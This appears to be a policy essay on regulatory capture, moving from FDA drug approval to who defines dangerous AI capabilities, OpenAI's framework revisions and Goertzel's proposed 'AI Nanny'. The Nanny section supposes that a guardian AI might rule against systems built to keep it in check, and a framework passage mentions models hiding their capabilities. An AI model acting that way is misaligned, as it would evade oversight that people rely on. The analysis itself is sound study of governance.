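An invented example shows both effects. Suppose four drugs each harm 8 in 10,000 patients, and every trial shows exactly that rate. The agency normally approves a drug once its estimate of the number harmed per 10,000, plus a margin, is no more than 10. The margin is 12 divided by the amount of evidence, measured in trials. The agency's initial guess about a new company's drug counts as one trial, and its experience with a familiar company counts as three.

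| Company | Agency's first estimate of harm | Most it will accept | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Familiar, average safety record | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Familiar, worse safety record | 8.5 | 10 | 4 |
| New, but some patients already have another drug | 8 | 9.5 | 7 |

After five trials, the new company has six trials' worth of evidence, so the margin is 2 and the total is 10. The familiar company with the worse record needs one fewer trial, even though the two drugs are equally safe and nobody has lobbied for either.

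### Telling the explanations apart

Carpenter's model doesn't rule out capture. When he also gives companies political influence in the model, the advantage of being first increases. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), which he wrote with Evan James Zucker and others, treats capture and the loss of pressure from satisfied patients as two possible causes of the same pattern.

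But the explanations make different predictions. If familiarity explains large companies' faster decisions, their advantage should shrink or disappear once researchers account for how many drugs each company has submitted before. If pressure from patients explains the head start for the first drug, that head start should depend on how well the patients are organised rather than on the companies.

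Some evidence is hard to classify as capture or not. A blog post, *FDA Serves Status*, quotes a study of 884 drug applications from 1990 to 2004, in which companies with higher status in the relevant field of knowledge got faster reviews. Status might be a reasonable clue to a drug's quality, but Kwak thinks it is also one of the ways officials come to share an industry's outlook.

The model's main weakness is that it takes the flow of applications as given, whereas real companies choose what to submit. Carpenter and Ting later modelled that choice in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. They find that when testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and to reject good ones from small companies, and that the pattern reverses when testing is long. So a regulator's mistakes can favour large companies under one testing regime and small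 ones under another, even if the companies' influence doesn't change.

### What an accuser should have to show

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into three requirements for anyone who alleges it. The accuser should:

- give a testable account of the public interest
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

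Many people who allege capture don't address the last requirement and offer a motive instead. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter lists other reasons why an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing voters, or may have sensible grounds for treating some companies differently. The economist Roger Noll noted that every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

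Carpenter and Moss give an example from workplace safety. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed they liked that the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. That may be true, but the limits could also have lasted because the public supported them or because American law is hard to change.

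The standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think airline route regulation probably comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove the industry's role. Cultural capture is even less likely to meet the standard, and Kwak concedes that it usually can't be proved.

There is good reason to be strict, though. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents that they had tried to influence. She gave them all the same definition of capture, but they disagreed about whether it had occurred. Groups that did not get what they wanted were more likely to say it had. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, attributes such disagreements to people's different values and different assumptions about what would otherwise have happened.

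### Did deadlines make drugs less safe?

The FDA's review deadlines are a good test of the standard. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency commits to reviewing applications within set times. Industry money now makes up nearly half of the FDA's budget, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026).

Carpenter found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or have other safety problems (FDAnews, *PDUFA Deadlines May Undermine Drug Safety, Expert Says*). He returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), written with Jacqueline Chattopadhyay and others. If he is right, the deadlines led officials to approve some drugs they should have studied longer.

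The FDA disputed this finding in 2008, when its staff wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that their own analysis of the agency's records did not support it. The agency also maintains that a deadline obliges it to give an answer, which may be a refusal. Supporters of the fees add that the money pays for the reviewers. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes the fee programmes as the backbone of the FDA's capacity to review products.

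Calling this capture requires a benchmark for the public interest. Carpenter has suggested using the law that Congress passed. By that benchmark, faster reviews were consistent with the public interest, because Congress had asked for them. *Funding the FDA* (O'Leary, 2013) notes that the Senate voted 92–4 to renew and expand the fees in 2012. But the law still required drugs to be safe and effective, so approving a drug before officials had resolved a serious doubt about its safety would have departed from the benchmark.

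Whether that happened depends on the disputed statistics. Even if they are right, they leave out the benefit to patients of getting useful drugs sooner. Faster approval also doesn't have to make drugs less safe. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study of an FDA programme for promising treatments for serious diseases, which brought drugs to market faster while maintaining safety standards. However, that programme gave companies extra guidance from senior regulators throughout development, so it is weak support for deadlines.

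The industry's part is easier to document. Companies negotiate the fees and the FDA's goals with the agency, and the results go to Congress as recommendations. In POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, Carpenter calls the arrangement "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda". This shows that companies, like many patients, worked for faster reviews, but not that they wanted careless ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the pressure on officials concerned their reputation rather than money. An agency afraid of looking slow might rush to meet any deadline, regardless of who had proposed it.

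Capture is therefore plausible here but unproven. The deadlines may still have been a mistake, which is a separate charge and needs less evidence.

### Corrosive capture

If the fees did capture the FDA, it was corrosive capture, because they made its reviews less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest required, rather than keeping new companies out. Carpenter and Moss expect companies to unite behind weaker rules more easily than behind a barrier to entry, because weaker rules can lower costs for every company in an industry, while a barrier helps some at the expense of others.

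Carpenter and Moss are more suspicious when an agency quietly weakens a rule than when elected politicians repeal it, because voters have repeated chances to judge the politicians. But an agency can also be lenient because people voted for a pro-business government. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied the American mine safety regulator, which critics had accused of serving mining companies. As Wallach recounts in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they found that enforcement depended partly on which party was in power and whether an accident had recently shocked the public.

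The older kind of capture does not fit the FDA's record on drugs well. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that drug companies and the American Medical Association had strongly opposed many of the agency's growing powers. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Kirk Raab, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, compared the FDA to a man with a machine gun whom the industry had better befriend. Wallach reports that Carpenter is more sympathetic to the charge of corrosive capture, because the agency's reliance on fees has let drug companies "shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated". In ProMarket, Carpenter called the FDA's regulation of medical devices a case of weak capture.

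Tobacco may be different. Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate cigarettes, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted to make it harder for new companies to compete. The FDA could be open to both corrosive capture by drug companies and entry-barrier capture by a cigarette maker.

Wallach also complains that people can allege capture without having to show why a policy is bad. This is a particular danger with corrosive capture. Anyone who says a rule is laxer than the public interest requires must already have decided how strict it should be, and for a new drug that is usually what the argument is about.

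### Too much caution

An agency can also be too strict without any company asking it to be. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, reporters can find their families, but usually nobody can identify the people who would have been saved by a drug it held back. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a useful one.

Carpenter's model assumes this imbalance. Any harm a drug does counts against the agency, but the agency considers the benefits only to the extent that patients and their allies press for them. A drug for people who are too few or too ill to campaign may therefore face a stricter test than an equally useful drug for a well-organised group. The agency in the model has no formal power to reject drugs, but it keeps waiting on some and never approves them.

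The harm done by this caution is hard to measure. In 1973 Peltzman estimated that the 1962 requirements, which had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescriptions would. His estimate required him to judge how many of the drugs kept off the market would have been useless, because blocking those counts in the FDA's favour.

Excessive caution can also look like entry-barrier capture. A delay that a large company can absorb may cripple a start-up whose investors are waiting for its only product. Someone who looked only at which companies survived might conclude that the large ones had arranged the delay.

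The people who wrote a guardian AI's threat definition would probably face the same imbalance in a worse form. If they left out a danger and a catastrophe followed, everyone would know whom to blame. If they banned a safe and useful technology, there might be no country left where anyone could see its benefits. Keeping developers away from the people writing the definition would not correct this imbalance and might make it worse, because the developer of a banned technology often has the strongest reason to point out that the ban goes too far.

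## Who defines dangerous AI capabilities today

As of December 2026, AI developers write the most detailed lists of dangerous AI capabilities, and they write them for their own models. Public bodies have begun to write their own lists, but they get most of their evidence from the same companies.

### Who writes the lists

Several large developers publish safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe these frameworks as sets of "if-then commitments", in which the company promises particular safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic's policy uses a series of AI Safety Levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.

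In each case the company chooses which dangers to cover, sets the thresholds, does much of the testing and can rewrite the document. Dow never had that much control over workplace chemical limits, which a committee had to approve. Outsiders, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test some AI models. But Yew and Judge note that the institute often withholds its results and does not reveal whether the company acted on them.

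The European Union's list has more authors. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, dates to July 2025, turns these duties into working rules. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission's AI Office, and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts. It names four dangers that every company signing the safety chapter must assess:

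- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Each company must then work out for itself whether its model poses other serious risks, and it supplies most of the test results. It can't change the code on its own, because revisions go through the AI Office, but it can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and show another way that it complies with the Act.

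*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing another publication, that the code grew weaker with each draft until its protections for human rights were optional. Capture could produce that pattern, but so could experts revising a first draft they found unworkable. Telling which happened would require comparing each change with what companies had asked for and with the reasons the drafters gave.

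Yew and Judge report that Google responded to an early draft of the AI Act by asking for open-source software to be out of scope. Google got roughly what it asked for, since the final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not those it classes as high-risk. Many independent programmers also wanted an exemption, so the request doesn't prove that Google caused the result.

The United States has no comparable law. It has a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

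Whoever drafts the minimum standards will have to decide whether to name any dangers. If the standards require only that a company follow its own framework, a company could leave a serious danger off its list and still comply in full. Much of the evidence would probably come from the companies themselves or from evaluators who work with them. Yew and Judge compare that kind of arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

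The US government also has an evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mehta reports that the government redirected it in 2025 towards standards and innovation, and that its evaluations now concentrate on "demonstrable" cyber, biological and chemical risks. Focusing on demonstrable risks is also a way of defining danger, since it favours risks that somebody has already shown in a test.

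### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. It tracked four categories of risk and graded each from "low" to "critical". On 15 April 2025 the company replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three categories and has a second tier of "research categories" for dangers the company thinks are worth studying but not yet ready for full tracking.

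| Danger | First version (2023) | Second version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; self-replication and hiding capabilities are research categories |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

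Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion. A higher score would therefore have required stronger safeguards or stopped a release. The timing isn't evidence that a model was about to score higher, though it looks convenient. OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk at the same time.

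OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

These measures work differently from the old category, because a tracked category makes the company test a model before release and can delay the release. A usage ban and an investigation deal with customers, mostly after they have the product. The Model Spec does apply to the model itself, but OpenAI describes it as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

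The second version also introduced a general test for dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Requiring a danger to meet all five criteria makes omissions more likely. If a danger belongs on the list and assessors have a 90 per cent chance of recognising that it meets each criterion, they will list it only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), assuming their mistakes are independent. The rule also keeps out more false alarms. A company that has to pay for tests and safeguards for everything on the list has a commercial reason to prefer fewer false alarms even if more real dangers are missed, but an understaffed safety team might make the same choice.

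Persuasion could plausibly fail several of the criteria. Propaganda is old, its effects usually build up slowly, and an experiment that shifts people's opinions by a few points doesn't show what would happen in an election. So OpenAI could have dropped persuasion in good faith.

Critics were still unhappy with the choice. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting its approach, and might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators or fold it into its existing policies. The blogger thezvi objected more bluntly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version because other laboratories' frameworks lacked it.

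That is the strongest point against the company. OpenAI can't have left persuasion out of the second tier only because it is hard to measure, since the tier includes models hiding their abilities, which is hard to measure almost by definition. Severity might explain the difference, because a model that copies itself or conceals what it can do could be much harder to stop than a persuasive one. Commercial interest might also explain it, since people pay for chatbots that are good at explaining, selling and arguing, and hardly anybody pays for one that hides its abilities.

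The revision did more than loosen the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" over a separate change, which dropped required safety tests for fine-tuned models, but he was happy overall to see the framework updated. A review called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

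None of this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because OpenAI was rewriting its own policy and no regulator was involved. The change would matter more if public rules adopted OpenAI's list. CAISI concentrates on dangers that closely resemble those OpenAI still tracks, but the resemblance doesn't show whether one influenced the other or both chose the risks that are easiest to demonstrate.

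Mehta's 2026 paper still cites the 2025 framework as OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI has kept the split between that framework and the Model Spec. OpenAI has less freedom in Europe because it signed the code of practice, which requires it to assess its most powerful models for harmful manipulation. That risk overlaps heavily with the category OpenAI removed.

### What 17 experts saw in 2024

The best-known study of industry influence on American AI policy predates all of these changes. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, asking congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups which channels of influence mattered most.

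| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which harms and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or equipping the researchers officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
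| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives' expertise or prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles or events with news outlets |

Companies come closest to defining danger when they set the agenda. One interviewee described companies hosting workshops that framed which harms from AI were important. Another complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the central ethical problem, and so drew attention away from jobs and inequality. A think tank executive said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's in effect set the agenda for regulation.

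Changing a technical threshold can have the same effect less visibly. Interviewees mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt every model in between from that presumption without anyone having to argue that any of them was safe.

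Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars.

The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation was for. They named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal was nearly as common. Since even the experts had no shared account of the public interest, it is hard to judge whether a list of dangers has moved away from it.

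The counts need some caution because Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed each person a table of possible channels, so the counts reflect which items people picked from that list. Agenda-setting got fifteen mentions and status got seven, but this does not mean that agenda-setting is twice as powerful. No government in the study had begun enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the results are best read as a record of what informed people saw and feared in early 2024.

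### What companies put in writing

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations, after checking its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have cited more sources than the others. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. That fits the earlier interviews,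 in which only one person mentioned information overload.

Companies may still have a large information advantage. A developer can describe tests on its own unreleased model without citing anybody, and a citation count would miss both that influence and whatever the developer chose to leave out. Interviewees described this sort of withholding in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews. The same dependence on companies for information shaped workplace chemical limits.

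Tran and colleagues also found that businesses were not especially likely to cite themselves. Thirty-eight organisations, 5 per cent of the total, produced 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups, compared with ten businesses. Businesses did stand out in how much of their self-cited research had not been peer reviewed, at 64 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. But the figure for businesses rests on only 117 citations. The study also cannot show what effect any of the evidence had, and many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule.

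### Harms left out, and safety as a shield

Some critics complain that industry keeps certain harms off the current lists. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for two: deskilling, where people lose abilities because they let AI do the work, and addiction to chatbots. They searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The documents regularly covered hate speech, illegal content, weapons and cyberattacks, but gave very little attention to deskilling and addiction.

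Research papers also rarely covered threats to thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on the subject among roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 papers that year dealt with AI safety, so these ten made up at most half a per cent of the safety papers.

They suggest several reasons, including that existing laws already cover other harms, that slow psychological damage is harder to detect than a toxic sentence, and that companies have no obvious economic reason to encourage people to use their products less. They present these as their own view, and their data can't show which of them apply. The search also covered only titles and abstracts at technical conferences, and a psychologist studying chatbot addiction would probably publish elsewhere. That weakens the finding about research, but it doesn't explain why the developers' documents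 contain so little on the subject.

Birhane and colleagues tried to map industry influence more broadly. They sorted it into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape the public debate were among the most common, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was one of the most frequent justifications. However, news articles overrepresent conflict, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

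The opposite complaint is that safety concerns protect dominant companies. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that powerful organisations could use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for three features that make AI especially prone to this: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The R Street Institute, a think tank, similarly warns that efforts to regulate AI risk could let industry steer the rules to its advantage.

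A company could plausibly push for a particular danger to be listed because the listing would hurt a rival. A required test that costs $5 million is a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business. The argument still needs evidence that a company has done this, and in 2024 the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had seen little of it.

Yew and Judge make a different charge, although people often confuse the two. They argue that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. In their account, companies present AI model testing as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support a law. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote about a California bill in 2024 that the young state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then help develop the science,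 which makes the voluntary system look more respectable.

The two positions are less contradictory than Yew and Judge imply. A test can be good enough to warn an engineer but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. Their case for suspicion would be much stronger if a company kept opposing binding rules after its tests had become reliable. They accept that the safety techniques may work, but argue that a technique can protect the public and also keep regulators away.

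The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, adds that concern about catastrophic risk brought governments closer to the technology industry. Its examples include Scale AI, which worked with the American and British safety institutes on standards for testing models. A government that wants to test for unfamiliar dangers may find few people outside the industry who know how.

People who make these complaints often disagree about AI policy, but both complaints can be true of the same list. A large developer would benefit from a list that included rare catastrophes, which need expensive tests, and left out everyday harms from its most popular products. OpenAI's current list looks a little like that. But someone with no stake in the company who thought a pandemic was worse than propaganda would write roughly the same list.

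### Moving between laboratories and government

The best-documented moves between AI companies and government involve people who make laws. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned that an aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The interviewees also named Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

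The public record on government evaluators consists mostly of individual appointments. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government, but their job histories are not evidence that any of them was lenient toward a company. Governments had good reason to hire from the companies, since few people elsewhere had comparable experience.

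One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s because few credible experts were independent of industry and would not later go to work for it. There are so few possible employers that an evaluator who annoyed one company could lose a large share of her future job offers. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked for that pressure among patent examiners, but nobody can do the same for AI evaluators while their institutes employ so few people and keep so many findings private.

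## Goertzel's AI Nanny: who would define its threats and what a definition would be worth

Today's lists of dangerous AI capabilities rely on companies and governments for enforcement. In 2011 Goertzel, a researcher who ran two computer science firms, proposed giving that job to a machine. He believed that technology would keep advancing, that small groups could do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that governments were already too slow to stop them. But he opposed a permanent halt to new technology. His compromise was an "AI Nanny", which would temporarily hold back dangerous inventions so that people could work out how to build much more powerful AI safely.

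### What Goertzel specified

Goertzel called the Nanny only mildly superhuman, though by this he meant as far above people as people are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots as well as watching the world through surveillance systems. Its programmers would give it seven goals:

- not to change its own goals
- not to increase its own intelligence quickly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
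- to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- not to do things whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
- to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals.

The figure of 200 years was more or less arbitrary. Goertzel's (2012) article *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* also allowed for a Nanny that would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever.

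Goertzel gave the Nanny no list of dangers. It would have to work out for itself which technologies threatened its other goals. A more intelligent AI built in secret would obviously count. Strong encryption might count too, because it would block the surveillance the Nanny relied on.

People would have two ways to restrain the Nanny, neither of which involves a vote. It would avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, but Goertzel did not say how large that majority had to be or how the Nanny would find out what people thought. It would also listen to anyone who thought it had misread its goals, which would help if it had misunderstood the right goals but not if its programmers had written the wrong ones.

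Goertzel admitted that nobody had a perfect solution to this. He imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny started work, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and he answered only "Oops." He sounded warier in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, where he said that locking one group's present values into a very powerful system could go wrong in many bizarre ways.

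### Who would build it

Goertzel saw two ways to set up an AI Nanny. One party could install it without consulting anyone else, and would then also decide what counted as a threat. Or the most powerful governments could install it together, which would require closer cooperation than they have now. They would have to negotiate the definition of a threat, and each would have its own companies and weapons programmes to protect.

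In 2011 Goertzel expected cooperation to become easier once world leaders saw the dangers. By 2026 he no longer expected it soon. He told Shapira that it was pleasant to speculate about a benevolent world government setting the pace of AI, but that geopolitics was not heading that way. If he had to either speed up or slow down all AI research, he would speed it up, because he thought his own group would get there before the big technology companies and the Chinese government.

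Goertzel also considered whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He thought fear would help deter them, since anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them to get it. He also thought open, international and democratic development would make the trick less likely. These safeguards address a hidden override, but an exemption in the published rules can give its holder some of the same freedom. Fear of capture would also do little to deter developers protected by an army.

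Goertzel was not worried that power would corrupt the Nanny, because he argued that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology and need not apply to a machine with fixed goals. Even if he is right, people with ordinary interests would write those goals.

### Narrower versions

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that building a safe Nanny would take most of the work of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel had already replied to a stronger complaint, that the Nanny would be harder to build than the superintelligence. He found this implausible because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals stable while repeatedly redesigning itself. That is a reasonable answer about engineering, but Muehlhauser and Salamon still have a good point, because somebody would have to specify the right goals for a machine much more intelligent than its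 programmers, and defining a threat is part of that job.

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* tries to avoid the problem by using less capable AI. Its "AI police" would be narrow systems, each good at particular tasks such as finding patterns in surveillance data. They would watch every laboratory that might be able to build a dangerous AI. Turchin thought the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, was most likely to create such a system, after using narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. He called this dangerous but realistic, and did not recommend it.

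This version would be easier to control, but it would give one security agency the power to define threats. Turchin worried that a centralised system might have a blind spot at its centre, and that corrupt officials might use it for themselves. An agency that ran the AI police could do secret research of its own without asking for an exemption.

*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes giving the Nanny's job to a computer copy of a human brain, which would be less alien than other AIs. What counted as a threat might then depend on one person's judgement. IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013) describes a milder "global AI nanny" that would help society monitor its own behaviour. If people kept the power to act on its warnings, controlling its definitions would be worth less.

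### Six decisions behind a definition

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defined as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". His bill would direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent it worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a guardian AI had to enforce a ban based on that one-line definition, someone would still have to make many decisions. Goertzel did not assign the decisions below to anyone, so the deciders in the table are guesses based on how existing hazard-defining bodies work.

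| Decision | What someone would have to settle | Likely decider | What the decider might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | Should the list also include engineered viruses, or AI that is merely as clever as people? | The builders | To leave off their own products and include their rivals' |
| Thresholds | Smarter at which tasks, and by how much? | A scientific panel | To be right, but also to keep good relations with future employers |
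| Standard of evidence | Must somebody prove a system dangerous, or must its developer prove it safe? | The panel or a security agency | To avoid blame for a catastrophe |
| New cases | Does a network of weaker AIs count as one mind? | The AI itself | To achieve the goals its programmers gave it |
| Exemptions | May a military laboratory build one? | Security agencies | To keep their own programmes and stop foreign ones |
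| Removals | Who can lift the ban if researchers find a safe method? | Whoever can change the AI's goals, if anyone can | To protect whatever they gain from the ban |

The standard of evidence can matter as much as the list of threats, because two panels that agree on every fact about a model could still make opposite decisions. Suppose both agree that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of escaping human control. A panel that bans only what is probably dangerous would allow it, while one that permits only systems with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of escape would ban it.

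A threshold can also change what companies say about their products. On the day Sanders made his proposal, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That claim is good advertising while such systems are legal, but under a ban OpenAI would have a strong reason to stress the model's limitations. It could also argue that the model was still under its control, and it would hold most of the evidence.

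New cases are hard to judge because nobody knows what future AI will look like. Goertzel told Shapira that he expected networks of AIs to form a "mindplex", more unified than a human society but less unified than a single mind. If a mindplex counts as "an artificial mind", the ban might stop companies from linking together AIs that are each legal. If it doesn't, a developer could get around the ban by splitting a superintelligence into parts. An AI that settled such questions itself would have no career or salary to protect, but it might still rule against anything that could limit its power to carry out its goals, including a system people had built to keep it in check.

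### What an exemption would be worth

Suppose a guardian AI bans all AI above a certain level of ability, but the rules exempt five developers because of their safety records. Without other competitors, the five raise their prices and earn an extra $10 billion a year. Higher prices and missing products cost a billion users a total of $12 billion a year.

| | Five exempt developers | A billion users |
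|---|---|---|
| Total gain or loss a year | $10 billion gain | $12 billion loss |
| Gain or loss for each | $2 billion gain | $12 loss |
| Money raised if each gives 1 per cent of that | $100 million | $120 million |

The users could outspend the developers if everyone gave that 1 per cent, or 12 cents. But if only one user in 1,000 did, the campaign would have $120,000. The developers are few enough to agree easily on a budget of $100 million, which is the advantage of small groups that Stigler described.

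An exemption is also worth more if it lasts. If investors discount future income at 5 per cent a year, an exemption that brings in $2 billion a year for 200 years is worth about $40 billion today. If a review ended it after ten years, the exemption would be worth about $15 billion. An AI that resisted changes to its goals for two centuries would therefore give companies a much stronger reason to influence the first draft.

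These figures leave out the ban's effect on safety. Suppose that, even with the exemptions, the ban reduces the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $10 billion a year on average. If developers' profits count as a benefit to the public, the public is still $8 billion a year better off than with no ban, so any capture is weak. If those profits are excluded, the public is $2 billion a year worse off and the capture is strong.

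Under Goertzel's majority goal, the users' objections alone would not be enough to protect them. A billion users are only about an eighth of the world's population, so even if they all objected, they would be nowhere near a strong majority. The goal does depend on what people would oppose if they knew about it, so a Nanny that could predict this would remove an important obstacle in Stigler's theory by sparing users the trouble of studying the rules and organising.

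### What the result depends on

The developers' advantage depends on the exemption staying closed to others. If 50 companies shared the same $10 billion, each would gain $200 million, and competition between them would probably reduce the total. The five developers also have to cooperate, although each might prefer to be the only exempt company.

The assumption that the losses are spread evenly is more doubtful, because businesses buy a great deal of AI. If 100 large companies bore half the cost, each would lose $60 million a year and could easily afford its own lobbyists. The exempt developers might then offer those companies discounts and leave smaller customers to pay, much as Posner thought regulated firms bought off groups with political influence.

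The deciders must also want something the developers can provide. A panel that cared only about safety would ignore the $10 billion, but a government that owned part of the companies might find it harder to ignore. Nolan (2026) reported in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that President Trump had suggested the US government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies. If the government owned a tenth of each exempt developer, its share of the extra profit would be $1 billion a year.

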